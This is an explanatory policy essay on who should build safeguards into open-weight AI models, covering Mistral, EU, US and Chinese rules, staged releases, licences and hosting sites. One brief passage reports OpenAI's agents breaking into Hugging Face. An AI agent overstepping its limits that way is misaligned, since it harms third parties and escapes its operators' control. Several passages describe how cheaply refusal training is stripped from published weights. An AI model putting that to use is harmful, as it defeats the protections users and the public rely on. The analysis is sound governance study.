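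## Who should add the safeguards, and what do laws and standards require?

Hadley would divide responsibility among developers, hosting sites, computing firms and users. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French company Mistral AI, thought in 2023, when the company published its first model, Mistral 7B, that whoever builds the application should make it safe. Governments have since placed some duties on model developers too, but they rarely require a particular safeguard.

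### The case for an unmoderated model

Mistral 7B answered questions that Llama 2 and ChatGPT refused, including one about making a bomb. "It was not a mistake," Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a conference in October 2023, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. In his view, the best route to safety is to build a model that can answer anything and have each application's developer instruct it on what to answer. The one duty he accepted for companies like Mistral was to give developers the tools to do this.

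The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar position by comparing language models with other technology. *LLMs are computing platforms*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, borrowed a scheme that sorts internet businesses by how much they should police their customers. A video site moderates a lot, a cloud company less, and an internet service provider hardly at all. Lambert put base models just above the cloud company, as infrastructure for others to build on, and chat models closer to the video site. Lambert also argued that if a company moderates the layer that everyone builds on, a rival can win its customers with a more "helpful" model.

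Researchers have their own reasons to want a raw model. While building an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, EleutherAI argued that some safety research, such as work on how models represent ideas internally, requires the weights of a large pretrained model. It also thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because this showed well-funded groups how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of people to cause nearly all the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. But it would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

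The argument that publishing base models helps research has held up well. Hawkins and colleagues could measure how chat training changed toxicity only because Meta and Google had published base models to compare with the chat versions.

Others object on principle to refusals set by the developer. In its launch announcement, Mistral called community development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". A refusal policy reflects one company's judgement about sex, politics or history, and a school in Senegal or a newspaper in Taiwan may not share it. Tse and colleagues count adaptation to regional needs and smaller languages among the main benefits of open weights. A base model reproduces the slant of its training text, but no one has trained it to avoid particular subjects.

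### What the argument leaves out

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, published the Mistral model's answers to 178 questions, some of them about violence and discrimination. Röttger mainly objected to the lack of disclosure, telling 404 Media (*$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*) that Mistral had not reported any safety tests or even mentioned safety, and that if it meant to publish an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. Mistral later added a note that the version trained to follow instructions "does not have any moderation mechanism".

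Someone could agree with Mensch about responsibility and still accept this complaint, because if application makers are supposed to add the safeguards, they need to know which ones are missing. The model's behaviour was also hard to predict. 404 Media found that it refused to explain how to beat a wife and suggested a therapist, but gave steps for attacking a woman in the street. A developer who tried only the first question might have concluded that the model was already safe.

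Mistral's note also shows that the dispute was about more than a base model. Mensch's comparison with a programming language suits a base model, but a model that already follows instructions is much closer to a finished product, and a small firm can offer it to customers the same day.

Mensch's division of labour also fails when the application maker adds no safeguards, such as when a toy company puts an open-weight model in a talking bear. Lambert had the same worry, and was more concerned about a model that children could prompt into saying awful things than about someone generating hate speech at home.

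Some safeguards can't be left to the application maker. A toy company can install a guard model, but it cannot remove knowledge of pathogens from weights that another company has trained. Only the few organisations that pretrain models can filter the training data. An idea in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost should be responsible for it. That test would make the model's developer responsible for data filtering and the toy company responsible for rules about what a toy may discuss with a six-year-old.

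Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the non-profit later expanded to cover open models, divides the work in much the same way:

- developers filter the training data, test for misuse before release, and supply instructions and safety tools;
- firms that adapt a model or build products with it add filters and tests suited to their use;
- hosting services review reports about the models they store and act on violations.

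For several tasks, the guidance also names a second party that should help. This makes it less likely that each party will assume another has done the job, though the guidance is voluntary.

### What the proponents do now

Mistral has partly kept Mensch's promise to provide tools. In November 2024 it launched a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories and uses the earlier messages in a conversation to judge the last one. "System level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments," the company wrote in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). The service requires an internet connection, so it is little use to someone who runs a model offline. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further testing of what its models could do. They also cited a report that Mistral had committed to the EU's code of practice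 for general-purpose models, which would require more of the company.

EleutherAI still favours open research models, but it has since helped to develop data filtering for them in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers can study the weights of a filtered base model as freely as those of an unfiltered one, unless they want to study the subject that was filtered out.

In an essay, Lambert thought the base models of 2023 were fine to release without filters, but expected that the strongest future ones might be too dangerous to publish. In that case, companies would offer those base models only through a hosted service and publish the weights of chat models with "moderately heavy filters". Lambert had not planned to reach this conclusion. A reader replied that anyone could undo those filters with further training, for perhaps 1% to 5% of the cost of pretraining. The $1,200 estimate for GLM-5.3 suggests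 that the reader's figure was, if anything, too high. Lambert remains sceptical of bans on open models.

### A raw base, a guarded chat model and an optional guard model

One compromise is to publish a base model, a chat model and a guard model. Researchers and specialist developers take the base model, most people use the chat model, which refuses some requests, and firms that want more protection install the guard model. NVIDIA's release of Nemotron 3 Ultra comes close to this.

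| Part of the release | Against accidental misuse | Against deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Little protection, but few ordinary users choose it | Gives an attacker a version with no refusals to remove |
| Guarded chat model | Protects people who use it as supplied | Stops some unskilled or impulsive users until they find a stripped copy |
| Optional guard model | Protects people whose product includes it | Can block requests in a hosted product, but not on a private copy |

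The arrangement suits well-meaning users if the safest option is also the easiest one. A pharmacy that follows the developer's instructions gets refusals and a filter, and a historian whose questions the chat model keeps refusing can use the base version. But because the guard model is optional, the maker of the talking bear will probably skip a separate download that slows the toy down. A developer could instead include the guard model in its sample code, switched on by default, so that a firm has to decide to remove it. Stability AI did this with the filter on the first Stable Diffusion.

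The compromise does very little to prevent deliberate misuse. But withholding the base version would inconvenience researchers more than criminals, at least while refusals remain easy to remove.

What the raw model learned in pretraining matters more. People often use "unmoderated" to mean both that a model has no refusals and that its developer removed nothing from its training data. But a developer can publish a base model that has never learned to refuse and knows very little about pathogens. This conflicts with Mensch's ideal of a model that can answer any prompt, but not with Lambert's comparison, since a cloud company can leave its customers alone without offering everything they might want.

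### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

An open-source developer is exempt from the first two duties if it uses a free licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption is based on the assumption that publication gives downstream firms the information they need, which is optimistic for accidental misuse. Even with the weights, somebody has to test the model to find out how it treats a user in crisis, or how much of its safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning.

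The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and all but the last mainly involve deliberate misuse. The code lists data filtering and refusal training as possible measures, and under it safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Refusal training in an open-weight model cannot meet that standard at present. Özcan and colleagues add that, because developers can't easily monitor an open model, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before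 release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream firms.

A firm that modifies a model can become a provider with duties of its own. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set a rough numerical threshold, which a modification meets if it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

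Very few people would cross that line. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, then spent 305 million trying to restore the missing biology:

**305 million ÷ 550 billion = about 0.06%**

They would have needed more than 180 billion tokens to reach a third. Removing refusals takes far less training than that, and editing the weights directly takes almost none. Someone who removes a model's refusals and republishes it could argue that these duties don't apply to them under the numerical test, although they have plainly increased the risk. The duties usually wouldn't apply either to a careless firm that weakens a chat model's safeguards by training it on customer-service records. The test identifies large modifications, which are often neither careless nor malicious.

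### Liability for defective products

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, deal with carelessness and cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

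This fits Mensch's view quite well. If a talking bear encourages a child to do something dangerous, the family can claim against the toy company, even though the company got the model free. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, so a university that publishes a research model should be exempt. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid services. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability for it.

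*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends building on this law so that commercial distributors are proportionately responsible for the foreseeable harms of open-weight models. It opposes closing access to the weights, which it says would only move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. Liability is a good way to make firms install guard models, because they have money to lose and customers who can identify them. It has little effect on anonymous people who publish models with the safeguards removed, and none on a group that intends to commit murder.

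### The United States

No US federal law requires a developer to build safeguards into an open-weight model. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for advanced models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main federal guidance on managing AI risks, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary.

States have gone further, though more cautiously than some legislators first wanted. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable if their models caused or "materially enabled" critical harms, and required them to build in a way to shut a model down. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the debate over how the shutdown rule would affect open-source development. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't shut down copies that other people run on their own computers.

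Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on transparency. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The Carnegie Endowment describes similar bills in New York and Michigan, and New York has since passed its version. Developers of open-weight models must comply if they are large enough, but they can choose which safeguards to use.

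California's definition of catastrophe excludes almost all the accidents that concern ordinary users, because a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A chatbot that gives wrong doses to 200 families in 200 separate conversations would probably not count. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft published in 2026, the Great American AI Act, left out the words "single incident". That omission could matter a good deal for open weights, whose harms may come from thousands of unconnected machines.

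The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Several of these companies publish open weights, and an auditor could check whether they tested altered versions of their models before release. But the list does not include Thinking Machines Lab or the Chinese developers.

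### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. As introduced, it would require developers to document their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November.

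Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the latest version of each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

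The SAFE AI sponsors do not mention open weights in their announcement, and the original FRONTIER Act sorted developers by size. The likely effect on open models therefore has to be inferred from the powers in the legislation.

Approval before release suits open weights best, because it comes while the developer still holds the only copies. But mistakes would be harder to correct, since a regulator can order changes to a hosted model after approving it but can't retrieve published weights. The regulator would therefore have to consider what the model could do after an attacker altered it. Worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would be the natural evidence.

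The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such an order could stop a hosted service or a planned release. For weights already in circulation, it could at most remove the main copies and slow the spread. Incident reporting, which both this proposal and the FRONTIER Act include, is also limited, because developers can report only the incidents they are told about.

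These powers mostly target severe harm, whatever the user intended. One provision of the SAFE AI Act addresses accidents and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. With an open-weight model, a court would also have to decide whether the fault lay in the original weights or in a downstream firm's changes.

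In September, Senator Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies, arguing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every company to have them. Monitors could see which safeguards a developer considered and rejected, but not what happens to a model after its release.

American rules would also cover only some of the open models that people download. Chinese models account for 17.1% of global downloads and American ones for 15.8%, according to MIT and Hugging Face figures cited by the think tank CEPA. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, as their abilities began to rival those of closed ones.

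### China

China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China, whether the models are open or closed. The operator of a Chinese chatbot must therefore moderate what an open-weight model produces, much as Mensch would want, but someone who downloads the same model in Brazil has no such duty. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the unusual dangers of advanced models.

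The more recent guidance deals with open models directly. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to work together on stronger rules for disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and making clear who is responsible for security.

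Disclosure mainly helps people who want to avoid accidents, because a firm that reads about a weakness can test for it. Bans on certain uses address deliberate misuse, but they don't stop anyone from running a private copy. The framework is guidance, so its effect will depend on whether developers and hosting sites adopt it, or officials later make parts of it binding.

### Green, yellow and red zones

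Tse and colleagues offer developers a more detailed procedure for deciding whether to publish at all. Their framework sorts models into three zones:

- **green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if others strip or maliciously fine-tune the model, so the developer can publish the weights with documentation and normal safety practices;
- **yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while evaluation continues;
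- **red:** the model crosses a line for a severe harm, such as biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

To decide whether a model crosses a threshold, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could withstand the damage. The model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous one year could therefore be acceptable the next, for example after hospitals have fixed the flaws it can exploit. An open-weight model should also reach each threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control access after release.

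The framework gives no formula or numerical cut-offs for weighing the four considerations, and the developer makes the judgement itself. Two honest teams could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to choose the green one.

The zones are designed mainly for severe harms, most of them deliberate. A model that often gets medicine doses wrong could still be in the green zone, since wrong doses cross none of the red lines. The framework deals with accidents elsewhere, for example by recommending guard models.

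### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The framework's main example comes from Z.ai, which helped write it. The company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which it first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then gave wider access to a hosted version. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the weights came out on 28 August. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI is the framework's other author, so this is not an independent assessment, but the delay did set a useful precedent.

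Z.ai had few options in two weeks. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. During that training, the model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai could no longer filter the pretraining data without starting again. It could train the model to refuse malicious tasks, but admitted it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published weights.

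Three days later, the startup in Palo Alto was selling a version with many refusals removed. By the framework's standard, GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone only if a copy with those refusals removed was also acceptable. Z.ai may have believed it was, but readers cannot check this from the model card, which lists results on 16 tests of ability and none on refusals or resistance to tampering. Hugging Face's page for the model showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

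If a developer decides after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework can only recommend that hosting sites and others in the ecosystem act. Staged release is therefore most valuable when the developer is prepared to stop after the first stage.

### What licences can do

Developers also try to control misuse through licences. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes responsible AI licences, which let people use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses. Ordinary open-source licences do not restrict what people use the software for. Meta and Google have written their own restrictive terms for Llama and Gemma. Usually only the rights holder can enforce such restrictions. Partnership on AI warns that they may drive people towards models with fewer conditions, and so reduce investment in the safest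 models.

Z.ai published earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. For GLM-5.3, Interconnects reports, companies must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if they sell access to models or fine-tuning services and their group revenue exceeds $10 billion in 12 months. Company size is a poor guide to carelessness or harmful intent. The rule covers a handful of very large companies that probably have security staff and moderation already, but not a startup that sells a version with the safeguards removed, a criminal group or a toy company.

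The documents that accompany models sometimes distinguish accidental from deliberate misuse quite well. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined such documents and found 87 instances of warnings about uses the model was not designed for, such as safety-critical systems, and 82 about deliberate misuse. A hospital can act on the first kind of warning. The second kind only shows a wrongdoer that the developer disapproves, although it may help a hosting site or a court to show that the wrongdoer knew this.

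### How restrictions disappear

A restriction is useful only if later users can find it, and most of them soon can't. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face. They traced more than a million links between models and the versions derived from them by fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes. They then checked whether 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions still showed any such restrictions.

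The share that did fell by half every 1.31 steps. This gives a simple approximation:

**share still showing a restriction after n steps = 0.5^(n ÷ 1.31)**

On that curve, about 59% of models show the restriction after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. Xu and colleagues also found that public information was clear enough to decide which restrictions applied to only 9% of models seven steps from the original. A merged model may have one parent with restrictions and another with none. Such models were slightly more likely to appear under a permissive licence than those whose parents were all restricted (6.6% compared with 4.5%).

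Licence terms can be lost when a model is fine-tuned because someone has to copy the text, whereas the model's abilities carry over in its weights. Terms are also lost when models are built into products. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning, such as those banning surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time along the whole chain from dataset to application.

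The legal duties in a model's licence may still apply after the licence label is lost. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, reads Hugging Face's terms of service as keeping the original licence in force when people redistribute a model. A well-meaning firm several steps down the chain could therefore break a rule it has no practical way of discovering, though the missing label makes no difference to someone who intends to break the rule.

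### Hosting sites

Hugging Face can take a model down, which a licence can't do. But its content policy depends on what a model was designed for, so the policy is easier to apply to a model whose uploader advertises it for cyberattacks than to a general model that merely no longer refuses harmful requests.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains why moderating AI models is unusually hard. A model can contain illegal material, like a video, but it is also an open-ended tool, like a computer. Moderators can check a video by watching it, but even a hundred prompts would show them very little of what a model can do. Laws on abuse-image generators help because they specify one purpose and make possession itself a crime.

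Hosting sites could also check models before publishing them. Partnership on AI suggests reviewing a model's documentation, testing and instructions for use. Such a review would catch cases where a developer forgot to mention that a model has no moderation, which is the fault Röttger found with Mistral. But it could slow down projects that publish new versions every few days, and might make a neutral host more like a publisher, with a publisher's legal responsibilities.

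A smaller change would be to fix the labels. Xu and colleagues simulated two policies. In the first, a site only copied restrictions from parent model to child, which needed almost perfect enforcement to make much difference because many chains begin with a model whose terms nobody recorded. In the second, the site required every uploader to declare the terms, and moderate enforcement was enough to help. The declaration could also record whether anyone had removed the model's refusals. Honest uploaders would then warn the toy company before it chose a model, but others could still lie.
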